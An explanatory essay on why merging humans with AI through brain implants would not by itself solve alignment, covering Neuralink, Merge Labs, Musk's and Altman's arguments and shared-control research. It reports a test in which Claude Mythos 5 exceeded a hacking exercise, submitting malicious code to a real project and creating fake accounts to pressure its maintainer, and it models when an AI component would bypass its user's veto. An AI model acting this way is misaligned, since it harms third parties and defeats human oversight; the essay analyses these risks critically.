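# Why merging with AI would not by itself solve alignment

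## What merging with AI means and why it is proposed as a safeguard

Merging with AI means joining a human brain and an AI system so closely that they think or act as one system. The idea long belonged to science fiction, but companies are now pursuing it, and some of their founders recommend it as a form of protection. They argue that if machines are going to become far more intelligent than people, people would be safer as part of the machines than separate from them. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink largely for this reason, as Tim Urban recounted in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (Wait But Why, April 2017). Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, judged a merge to be humanity's probable best case in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, and has since co-founded a company called Merge Labs. Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher known for predicting a technological "singularity",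 also wants people to merge with their machines, though he talks more about the benefits than about avoiding danger.

The danger that worries Musk and Altman is in large part a failure of alignment. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, which is a different problem from making it capable. For example, a navigation app may be programmed only to find the quickest route, even though most drivers would also want to avoid speeding past a primary school as children arrive. Better maps and faster processors would help the app find quicker routes, and one of them may go past the school, but these improvements would not change its goal. Somebody would still have to correct the goal, and if a system can outplan its makers, they may not get the chance.

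### What a brain-computer interface does

Most plans for a merge depend on a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer and records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or both. Read access is the ability to record brain activity, and write access is the ability to change it.

Neuralink's first product reads signals from the brain. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Ashlee Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, describes the operation on the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons. When Arbaugh thinks about where a computer cursor should go, a decoder (the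 algorithm that turns recorded signals into commands) moves it there.

Blindsight, Neuralink's second product, is designed to write signals into the brain. A camera captures the scene, a processor converts the picture into electrical pulses, and an implant delivers them to the visual cortex, where they should produce spots of light that a blind person can see. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reported on 3 December that Musk expected the first human implantation soon.

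By late 2026, implants could restore particular abilities lost to illness or injury. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with a paralysing nerve disease who had used his speech implant every day for two years without researchers present. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) describes a paralysed man who had recovered some use of his arm and some sense of touch. Neither device connects its user's thinking to an AI agent's.

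A merge would need much broader access to the brain. Most implants sit in one area chosen for the task, such as the motor cortex for moving a cursor or the speech centre for talking. Vance explains in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that electrodes work best close to the neurons, but that they can damage more tissue the deeper they go, and scarring weakens the signal over time. A thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are distributed all over the brain. Aleph builds a rival technology and has an interest in making electrodes look limited, though Merge Labs' founders also complain about these limits. They hope to read the brain with ultrasound, helped by proteins that make neural activity easier to detect, and expect the work to take many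 years.

### Four meanings of "merging"

Advocates use "merging" for at least four arrangements. The differences matter for alignment because they affect whether the artificial part has separate goals, and whose goals those are.

The least ambitious form of merging is a faster interface to an AI that remains a separate system. Kurzweil described something like this in September 2026 when he said that "ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain". *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) also reports that he described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. In August 2025, Altman similarly wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, adding "Maybe I want read-only", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. Such an interface would let the user reach the AI without typing, but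 the AI would keep whatever goals its makers gave it. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, suspects that most merge proposals offer only a faster interface, since a person at a keyboard can already give an AI the same feedback more slowly.

Other proposals would extend the brain with something that has no goals, such as a more reliable long-term memory or a working memory that holds about eleven items at once instead of about seven. In Wait But Why, Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam imagined a further stage in which a person who wanted a fact would simply know it, without being able to tell whether it came from the brain or from the cloud. Because an extension like this has no goals that could conflict with its owner's, the enlarged mind would pursue only what the person does.

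Musk means something stranger, a "tertiary layer" of the mind on top of the limbic system and the cortex. This layer would be an AI system that runs in the cloud and is customised for its user, who would experience its activity as their own. If the AI solved a problem, the user would feel that they had solved it, and if it objected to a plan, they would feel they were arguing with themselves. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk told Urban. But to object to a plan, the layer has to compare outcomes and rank some above others, so it has something that functions as a goal, however much it feels like part of the person.

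The last meaning of merging is moving the whole mind into a computer, usually called uploading. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account, Torres (2026) argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species. An uploaded person would be software, with no biological brain left to connect through an interface.

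Altman has used the word "merge" for both the first and the last of these arrangements. In his 2017 essay, he even allows for a merge without any device, in which people "just become really close friends with a chatbot". The case for merging as a safeguard, however, relies mostly on Musk's version, because it is the only one in which a highly capable AI agent becomes part of a living person.

Merging is also distinct from other uses of the same hardware. The philosopher Robert Long divides proposals for brain interfaces into three kinds, and niplav uses the same division. Enhancement would make people more intelligent. A merge would join them to AI systems. An alignment aid would use recordings of brain activity to teach an AI system what people value or approve of, and the AI could remain entirely separate from the people recorded. One device might serve all three purposes, but success at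 one would not show that it could do the others. For example, an interface that gave researchers excellent data about human approval might be useless for thinking jointly with a machine.

### The case for merging

Musk explained his reasons at length in his conversations with Urban, and Altman's essay argues more briefly for much the same conclusion. Their combined arguments, in their strongest form, are as follows.

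1. AI systems will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody is going to prevent it. Altman wrote that superhuman AI will come unless humanity destroys itself first. In 2015 Musk still held that no one should build it; by 2017 he had concluded that his warnings had no effect.
2. A separate AI of that kind may pursue goals contrary to human interests, and people may be unable to stop it. In Altman's version, two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.
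3. AI stays separate from people largely because they exchange information with it so slowly. Musk's example is a person moving two thumbs on a phone. An AI that finds people too slow to talk to will go its own way.
4. Brain interfaces can raise the rate of exchange by orders of magnitude, enough for an AI to become part of a person.
5. An AI that is part of a person will act on that person's will, and so will not turn on them.
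6. If billions of people have such an AI, no single person and no single machine can easily overpower the rest. "If everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great," as Musk put it; the trouble starts when there is only one Superman.
7. The other options are worse. People who stay separate will be left behind, and the best they can expect is the life of a house cat.

Therefore people should merge with AI, and they should have the means to do so before machine intelligence gets too far ahead of them.

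The main disagreement is about what a faster connection would achieve, more than about the danger from AI. For the sake of argument, niplav, who doubts that brain interfaces will do much for alignment, starts from a similar picture of that danger. The disputed claims are that a faster connection would bring humans and AI closer, and that this closeness would give them a common will. Musk supports these claims with a comparison in which the AI would relate to the cortex roughly as the cortex relates to the limbic system. He does not describe how a faster connection would change what the AI is trying to achieve.

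Musk also does not claim that merging would be a complete solution. When Urban said that even an interface to the whole brain would leave people thinking far more slowly than computers, Musk agreed, but defended the plan as the best direction available: "Does it solve all problems? No. But is it directionally correct? Yes." Showing only that merging is an incomplete solution therefore does not refute him. A stronger objection would be that the original problem recurs inside the merged system, or among the people and machines around it, and is no easier to handle there.

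Musk feared both an AI that escapes human control and a small group that monopolises AI. Spreading merged AI among billions of users is his answer to the second fear. Urban thought it would also help with the first, because AI systems spread among many people would have varied goals and could check one another. This argument for wide distribution could hold even if a merged AI kept some goals of its own, provided that enough people had one and that the systems did not all go wrong in the same way.

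Altman's essay puts less weight on bandwidth. He hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", which is about goals, but he did not explain how electrodes or chatbots would produce that care. He also believed that the merge had already begun, through phones, search engines and social media feeds. He described this early stage critically, writing that the algorithms optimised for what their creators told them to in ways no human could have worked out, and that he had found himself addicted to the internet.

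### How the aims have shifted

The same people have recently put much less emphasis on protection. Altman still expects the change to come gradually: "the merge happens slowly", he wrote in 2025, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. But the mission of Merge Labs, as set out in OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent, and that AI will help by interpreting intent from limited and noisy brain signals. The announcement promises safe devices but does not claim that they will make AI safe. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that an interface matters as much as artificial general intelligence itself, because it would make that intelligence meaningful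 to people and widen their experience of the world. Kurzweil gave a similar reason in September, saying that the point of being human is to reach new frontiers and "expand who we are".

Musk's position has changed too. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In 2017 Altman used "biological bootloader" to describe the fate that humanity would avoid through a successful merge. By October 2026 Musk was saying that serving as the bootloader for machine intelligence could count as a success, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), although he still warned about the risks of AI. The older argument still has defenders. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for instance, says it is hard to imagine how people will keep their collective grasp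 on the world without an accelerated fusion of man and machine.

### What the case leaves open

No one, as far as niplav could find, has published a clear account of how merging would make AI go well, and the essay tries out several possibilities to fill the gap. A person with an interface might rate the outcomes that an AI proposes, and the AI would then look for ways to reach the ones with the highest ratings. Human thinking might replace the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as its long-term planning. Or the person might have the power to overrule what the AI decides to do. These are quite different machines, and Musk's description of a further layer of the mind does not settle which of them he has in view. Whichever it is, the case for merging leaves a number of questions unanswered:

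- Where would the goals of the AI component come from, and what would make them match the person's?
- When the person and the machine favour different actions, which of them decides?
- Could a machine that adapts to its user also lead the user towards the choices that suit the machine?
- If a device can change what a person wants, in what sense does the merged system still follow that person's will?
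- Would the link let a person see what the AI is aiming at, or would it mainly let the AI see into the person?
- Would people whose intelligence had grown enormously keep the good goals they started with?
- Who would merge first, and could everyone else trust them with the power it gave them?
- Would a human brain hold the merged system back, and would its owners then be tempted to leave the human out?
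- What would protect anyone from the AI systems that never merged with a person at all?

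## Why the AI part would still need aligned goals

The AI component of a merged system either has goals of its own or has none. If it has goals, someone must make them match its user's before connecting it to a brain. If it has none, someone must have built a machine that can keep pace with the most capable AI systems but reliably has no goals. Nobody knows how to do either with confidence. A safe merge would therefore depend on progress in alignment, the problem merging was supposed to avoid.

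This dilemma is the central objection to merging as a safeguard. Merging could still be worthwhile for other reasons, and an aligned AI might suit a brain very well. But as niplav remarks, using a brain interface to align an already aligned AI is trivial.

The AI in Musk's tertiary layer would need a goal even if, as a defender might argue, it had no fixed goals and took them from its user from one moment to the next. That goal would be to do what the user wants, and alignment researchers are trying to give machines that goal. The AI's makers would have to decide which brain signals count as wanting. A smoker trying to quit may crave a cigarette intensely and still, on reflection, prefer not to have one. A device that went by the strength of the signal would order the cigarettes. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its final values separate from its habits and from the things it values only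 as means, at least in a form that an AI system could use.

Even a perfect measurement of what people want could be a bad target for an AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, notes that a machine built to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that their desires became very easy to satisfy. A machine with write access to a brain would already have a way to do this.

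### A powerful machine with no goals

Some useful additions to a brain, such as a more reliable memory, have no goals. But a better memory would not let anyone keep up with an AI that invents things, makes plans and carries them out. A person could keep up only if the artificial part did some of the planning.

Both making a plan and objecting to one require the AI component to have something like a goal, because it has to rank the options. Suppose a businesswoman who has merged with an AI wants her company to survive a lawsuit. If the AI component ranks strategies by how likely they are to win the case, the one it recommends may include intimidating a witness. She can reject that strategy if she notices the intimidation. But if the component makes hundreds of smaller choices for her every minute, she will not notice most of them.

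A designer could try to keep such goals short-term by adopting niplav's suggestion that people do the long-term planning and leave only short-term plans to the AI. The merged system would then plan for the long term only as well as its human part could, which would defeat much of the purpose of merging. Someone would also have to verify that the AI component makes only short-term plans. Good behaviour in testing would be weak evidence, because a system with long-term goals may behave just as well until it has an opportunity to advance them.

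### What a faster link would add

The advocates' case relies on speed, but in niplav's view a faster link between a person and an AI would add no new kind of oversight. A person needs no implant to give an AI feedback, examine the workings of a neural network or analyse how a trained system makes its choices. If researchers had a form of interaction that made AI systems aligned, a faster link would let them do more of it. They do not have one, so the link would speed up methods that do not achieve alignment.

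The essay then argues that any gain would be temporary, because a faster link multiplies a person's abilities by a fixed amount while the AI keeps improving. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI component makes 100 decisions an hour and its user can check 10 of them. A link that doubles the user's speed raises this to 20, or one in five. If the next version of the AI makes 200 decisions an hour, the user is back to checking one in ten. After another doubling, the user checks one in twenty, which is less oversight than before the link was installed.

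More generally, a link that makes a person *k* times faster offsets log₂ *k* doublings of the AI's ability, so a twofold gain offsets one doubling. Musk expects gains of several orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold gain would offset about ten doublings. If AI ability doubled every year, that would offset about ten years of AI progress, assuming that people could understand a thousand times as much information and not only receive it.

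The best reply to the constant-factor argument is that ten years could be very valuable. Sotala and Yampolskiy count merging with machines among the most promising responses for the medium term, though for the long term they put more hope in AI systems that learn human values or have human-like minds. They report that Kurzweil thought connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. The extra time would be useful if researchers spent it on alignment. But brain interfaces would also speed up the people who make AI more capable, as niplav points out, and those people could use up the extra time as fast as the interfaces created it. niplav allows for an exception if one company gains a long lead in the technology and supplies it only to organisations working on alignment.

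If the AI does part of the user's thinking, the user's thinking improves whenever the AI does. An advocate of merging could argue that the user would therefore never fall behind the AI. But the improvement is in the AI component, so the user would be relying on that component to check itself, which works only if it is already trustworthy.

By the end of the essay, niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, had raised an estimate of the value of brain-interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. niplav did not raise it further mainly because of the argument that a constant speed-up changes nothing fundamental.

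### Why an AI might remove its human part

A merge might also give an AI component a reason to get rid of the person. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any final goal. More resources and freedom from interference are useful whether the agent is trying to cure a disease or corner the market in tin. niplav applies this idea to a merge with an AI whose goals differ from its user's. If the user can interfere with the AI's actions or change its goals, the AI will achieve less of what it aims at than it would alone, so it has a reason to take that power away.

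A small calculation shows when this reason would be strong enough to act on. Suppose the AI component scores its own plan at 100 and the user's favourite alternative at 20, and that there is a 10% chance the user will overrule it. Its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. Suppose also that getting around the user would cost it 3 points in effort and risk. It would then score 97, so a machine that picks the highest score gets around the user. In general this pays whenever

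*p* (*V* − *v*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of being overruled, *V* and *v* are the scores of the machine's plan and the user's, and *c* is the cost of getting around the user.

In the formula, giving the user a better veto raises *p*, which strengthens the machine's reason to avoid the veto unless the better veto is also harder to avoid. A more capable machine will probably find easier ways around people, which lowers *c*. Neither problem arises if the machine's goal is to give the user what the user wants, because it would then score the user's correction above its own mistaken plan. *V* − *v* would be negative, and the machine would do better by leaving the user in charge. A faster connection does not change the sign of *V* − *v*, which depends on the machine's goals.

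An AI could bypass its user without hurting anyone. If it ran in the cloud, as Musk's tertiary layer would, it could carry on some of its work through other computers. It could also learn which proposals its user never questions. If the device had write access, the AI might be able to act on the user's brain directly.

Current AI systems sometimes treat people as obstacles, though the evidence comes from unusual conditions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43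 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who could refuse the code. The institute reported no resulting harm.

A maintainer who can reject code is in roughly the same position as a merged person who can reject a plan. But the exercise asked the model to break into things, and the model stayed within bounds in most runs, so the incident is poor evidence of a general tendency to remove supervisors. In a follow-up test more relevant to merging, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. An AI can evidently recognise a harm and cause it anyway,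 so a neural link that taught an AI everything about its user's values would not ensure that the AI acted on them.

Defenders of merging can fairly object that the calculation treats the AI as a maximiser, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score. niplav makes this assumption explicitly, arguing that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. Real systems may not work this way. An AI designed to stop at any score above 90 would stop at 92 and leave its user alone. But that good behaviour would come from its design, so the AI would behave just as well on a laptop as in a merge. Someone would first have to work out how to build a powerful AI that stops at a good enough score, which niplav describes as an open problem.

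### The comparison with the limbic system

Musk's best argument that an AI could share a person's will is that the brain already contains a similar partnership. The limbic system, a group of older structures involved in emotion and drives, makes a person hungry or afraid. The cortex can do algebra and plan a career, but it spends much of its time working to keep the person fed and safe. If a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one in the brain, perhaps an AI could serve the cortex in the same way.

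niplav calls the comparison leaky because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals, which is what an unaligned AI would be. As it stands, this misses Musk's version, in which the AI takes the place of the cortex and the cortex takes the place of the limbic system. The cortex really is the more capable partner. The objection has to be that the cortex did not get its goals independently of the systems it serves.

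Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how the cortex gets its goals in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. In his account, the learning part, which includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain, begins life with almost no useful knowledge and acquires its skills and beliefs from experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes lay down most of its circuits, which produce the basic drives and send the reward and punishment signals that train the learning part. This division differs from Musk's, since Byrnes puts several limbic structures on the learning side, and not all neuroscientists accept that the cortex starts out so nearly blank.

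If Byrnes is broadly right, the cortex does not serve hunger because it has a fast connection to the hypothalamus. It does so because, from infancy, signals from the steering part have shaped what it treats as worth doing. The two also live or die together. An AI component would lack these ties:

| What ties the cortex to older brain systems | What an AI component would have |
|---|---|
| Reward: the steering part supplies the signals that train it. | Its developer chose the signals that trained it. |
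| Development: it learned its goals inside one person, over many years. | It learned from other people's text and from its developer's tests before it met its user. |
| Survival: it dies when the body dies. | It runs on servers and can outlast its user. |

Engineers might restore some of these ties. They could train the AI on its user's reward signals, though they would have to decide which signals to trust, as with the smoker. They could also let each AI learn alongside one person for years, or make it shut down when its user died. An AI that seeks to keep running would then have a reason to keep its user alive, but not to let the user make decisions, since it would also keep running if the user were permanently sedated.

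Close, lifelong contact does not guarantee shared values, even between people. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of psychopaths, who grow up among other people, share a language with them and can understand what they care about. Some researchers believe that therapy fails to change violent psychopaths and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others, although Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite a more hopeful view. They conclude that the values a mind can adopt depend partly on how it is built. Better communication with an AI built very differently from a human mind may likewise improve its understanding of people without making it care about the same things.

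### An extension that learns inside the brain

Advocates' most promising reply also depends on how minds are built. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that engineers could, in principle, make an artificial extension that used the brain's own basic architecture and gradually became part of it. A person who grew more intelligent this way might stay roughly human and keep their original values. But connecting a brain to software that worked very differently could change how the brain operated, and even small differences might produce "cyborg values" that ordinary people do not share.

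Byrnes's account helps explain why the reply could work. The extension would be extra, artificial learning tissue. It would start with no goals, and the person's own drives would train it, as they had trained the cortex. The system would therefore contain no separate AI whose goals someone had to correct.

This is far from what the companies propose. Engineers would need to know how the cortex learns, and to connect the extension to the brain far more widely than present implants allow. In Altman's example, a person thinks a question and ChatGPT responds, but OpenAI has already trained ChatGPT to behave in certain ways. An extension that began blank might also take years to become useful, and the argument for merging is that people have little time.

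The brain's drives also might not train a much larger learner safely. People have already found ways to satisfy those drives without getting what they evolved to secure. For example, artificial sweeteners taste sweet but supply almost no energy. A mind with much more learning capacity might find many more such shortcuts, some with much worse consequences.

Even if all this went well, the extension would be safe because of where its goals came from. Sotala and Yampolskiy list human-like architectures among the best long-term approaches to making AI safe, whether or not it is connected to a person. The reply is therefore a way of doing alignment, and anyone who uses it to defend merging has accepted that alignment comes first.

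### How far anyone can certify an AI's goals

Anyone planning to connect a powerful AI to a brain would want evidence about its goals first, but in late 2026 there is little. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether AI systems might work against human control as they grow more powerful. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the tests. Ajeya Cotra investigates such risks at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and was expressing a personal view.

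The most detailed attempt at a safety argument is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they did have such a misalignment, the company thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, or harmful tendencies that appear only in particular circumstances. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the overall risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

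In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

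Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for only minor changes and no redactions. The reviewers' verdict was less reassuring than the one in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which in March had found the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. Neither review found that Anthropic's models were secretly pursuing dangerous goals, but the available methods could not confidently rule this out.

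Little of this reassurance would carry over to a merge. The reviewers called the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, whereas Musk and Altman propose merging as protection against machines far more intelligent than people. Anthropic's defences include sandboxing (running a model in a closed computing environment) and software that blocks or reports suspicious actions. A company could still monitor a merged AI's computations in the cloud, but it could hardly keep the AI in a sandbox, because the merge is meant to let the AI take part in what a person thinks and does.

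## How a brain interface divides control between person and machine

Even if an AI component had goals close to its user's, the two would sometimes favour different actions, and the device would need a rule for choosing between them. Brain interfaces for paralysed people already contain such rules. Many use shared control, in which the final action combines the person's command with the machine's choice. These devices move cursors and robot arms, which is far from joint thinking, but researchers can measure how they divide control between person and machine.

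### From a brain signal to a movement

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, describe an interface that reads brain activity through a cap of electrodes on the scalp, without surgery. Suppose a man with paralysed legs is using it to move a cursor to a target on the left of his screen. His command passes through five stages:

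1. Recording. The man tries to move his left leg. The leg stays still, but the attempt changes the rhythm of electrical activity over his motor cortex, and the cap picks up the change along with a lot of noise.
2. Decoding. Twenty times a second, a neural network examines the latest second of recording for signs of four actions: moving the left leg, the right leg or both legs, or keeping still. These stand for left, right, up and down. A Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating motion from noisy measurements, turns the network's output into a speed and direction.
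3. Inference of intent. A second network, the "copilot", receives the cursor's position and decoded velocity and estimates which of nine possible targets the man wants. Nobody tells it the right one.
4. Assistance. The copilot gives each target a pull on the cursor, as if the target carried an electric charge. Together the pulls make a second velocity.
5. Output. The software adds 0.6 times the decoded velocity to 0.3 times the copilot's, and the cursor moves.

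The machine's assumptions enter at the second stage, before the copilot acts. The decoder has only four commands, so whatever the man is thinking comes out as a mix of left, right, up and down. The Kalman filter assumes that the cursor will keep moving roughly as it was. When the researchers tune the filter to a user, they assume he was trying to reach the target on the screen. The copilot relies on stronger assumptions: that he wants to reach one of nine places, and that he behaves like the simulated users the researchers trained it on.

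Scalp recordings are too noisy to carry a precise path, so the system needs these assumptions, but they become a problem when the user wants something else. If the man tried to draw a circle around a target, the copilot would pull him into the target. Lee and colleagues propose using the decoder without the copilot for tasks with no fixed goals, such as drawing, but the software would first have to detect that he was drawing.

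### Who prevails when the two disagree

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, gave a general description of such systems, which they call policy blending. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αm*

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's choice, *u* is the resulting action, and *α* is the machine's weight. The person has full control when *α* = 0, and the machine does when *α* = 1.

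Suppose a cursor can move right (+1) or left (−1). The person aims right, the machine aims left, and the machine's weight, *α*, is 0.7. The combined command is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so the cursor moves left. The person's effort only slows it down. To stop the cursor, the person would have to send a command of about 2.3, which is impossible if the device caps commands at 1.

If the person and the machine both aim to the right, the cursor moves right at full speed whatever the value of *α*. A demonstration in which the two agree therefore can't show which of them would prevail if they disagreed.

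Designers have a good reason to raise *α* as the machine improves. Suppose the decoded command and the machine's guess are both noisy estimates of the target the person has in mind, with independent errors that average out to zero. The blend with the smallest average squared error gives the machine a weight of

*α* = *σₕ*² / (*σₕ*² + *σₘ*²)

where *σₕ*² and *σₘ*² are the variances of the person's and the machine's errors. If these are 4 and 1, the best *α* is 0.8. If better training cuts the machine's variance to 0.25, the best *α* is about 0.94, and the person's share has fallen from 20% to 6% without anybody deciding to push the person out. But the calculation only makes sense if the machine is estimating the person's target. If it is aiming at something else, a high *α* delivers the wrong thing more accurately.

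Engineers often let *α* vary from moment to moment. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems typically give more assistance the more confident they are in the intent they have inferred. But a machine can be confident and wrong, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects by moving their own arms. In a timid mode, the robot's help grew with its confidence but never took control away. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. On half the tasks, the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was nearer, which at first was the wrong one.

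Every student preferred the aggressive mode when the robot was right and the task was hard, but when the robot was wrong they clearly preferred the timid mode and finished sooner with it. Over all the tasks, which took about 28 seconds on average, the aggressive mode added 19 seconds. The robot's confidence depended only on how close the student had come to the object it had chosen, so it could be very high for an object that the student was just reaching past.

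### When overriding a person helps

People also make mistakes, so a machine that always obeys will sometimes serve them badly. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when a robot does better by disobeying. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. Only the person knows how much each outcome is worth, but the robot can learn about this from the orders. The person sometimes errs, giving order *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*), where *Q*(*a*) is the order's true value. The person almost always gives the best order when *β* is near zero, and the orders are close to random when *β* is very large.

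The researchers then compare the value of what the robot does with the value of what the person ordered. For an obedient robot the difference is always zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. They prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person and chooses the action that looks best given its current estimate of the person's preferences, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. It also has more to gain when the person is error-prone, although it learns more slowly from that person's orders.

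This result favours assistance in brain interfaces, where a noisy decoder can garble commands and make even a perfectly sensible user look error-prone. But the result depends on the robot's model. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that a simulated person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a robotic arm's software might represent only how near and how full each mug is, while its user keeps choosing the far mug because the near one has a cracked handle. Because the software cannot represent the crack, it may attribute these commands to noise and fetch the near mug.

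Superfluous features in the robot's model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can make sense of each order separately. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

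All of this assumes that the robot is trying to achieve what the person values, even while it is uncertain what that is. The proof therefore does not apply to someone merged with an AI component that has other goals.

Some methods go beyond blending and never pass the person's command to the motors. The software uses the command only as evidence about which goal on a fixed list the person has, then takes the action that looks best given the probability of each goal. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyzes one popular method of this kind mathematically and finds that the user can obtain only actions that are best for some mixture of the listed goals. In open space, if the robot starts outside the area that the goals enclose, the software will drive it into that area no matter what the user does.

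They also found that evidence about the user's goal accumulates, so a person who steers towards one goal for ten seconds and then changes their mind may have to steer towards the new goal for about as long before the machine responds. Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence fade, which would limit the delay but would not let the user choose a goal that is missing from the list.

### What the copilot did for its users

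*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested AI copilots with four people, three without disabilities and one paralysed from the waist down. In the cursor task, each participant had to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. According to a 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the paralysed man's hit rate 3.9-fold and the other participants' 2.1-fold.

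The preprint's measurements suggest that the copilot mostly helped users stay on a target after they had touched it. It did not significantly shorten the time they took to touch the target, but the median time they spent drifting off and finding it again fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The copilot's pull grew as the cursor approached a target, so the machine had most influence at the end of a movement, after the person had indicated where to go.

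In the second task, participants steered a robot arm over a table to pick up coloured blocks and put them on coloured crosses. A camera system located the blocks and crosses. The copilot automatically grasped a block whenever the gripper came within 2.54 cm of it, and released the block near a cross. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and in 63 of 80 with it. In a longer version, which required placing four blocks in order, the paralysed man put 93% of the blocks in the right place, taking about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

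The arm comparison exaggerates how much the copilot's intelligence contributed, because the unaided users also had a clumsier way of grasping, which required them to hold the arm nearly still for four seconds. The copilot also made mistakes. In one early trial, it passed over the block the man needed and picked up another.

A natural check would be to run the copilot with no person attached, or with random signals in place of a person's. Neither the preprint nor the published supplement reports such a run. In the arm task, the copilot would obviously fail alone, because it could not move the arm across the table. The result is harder to predict in the cursor task, where a trial failed only when 24 seconds ran out. A fast enough copilot could have succeeded every time without brain signals by visiting all eight targets and pausing at each one.

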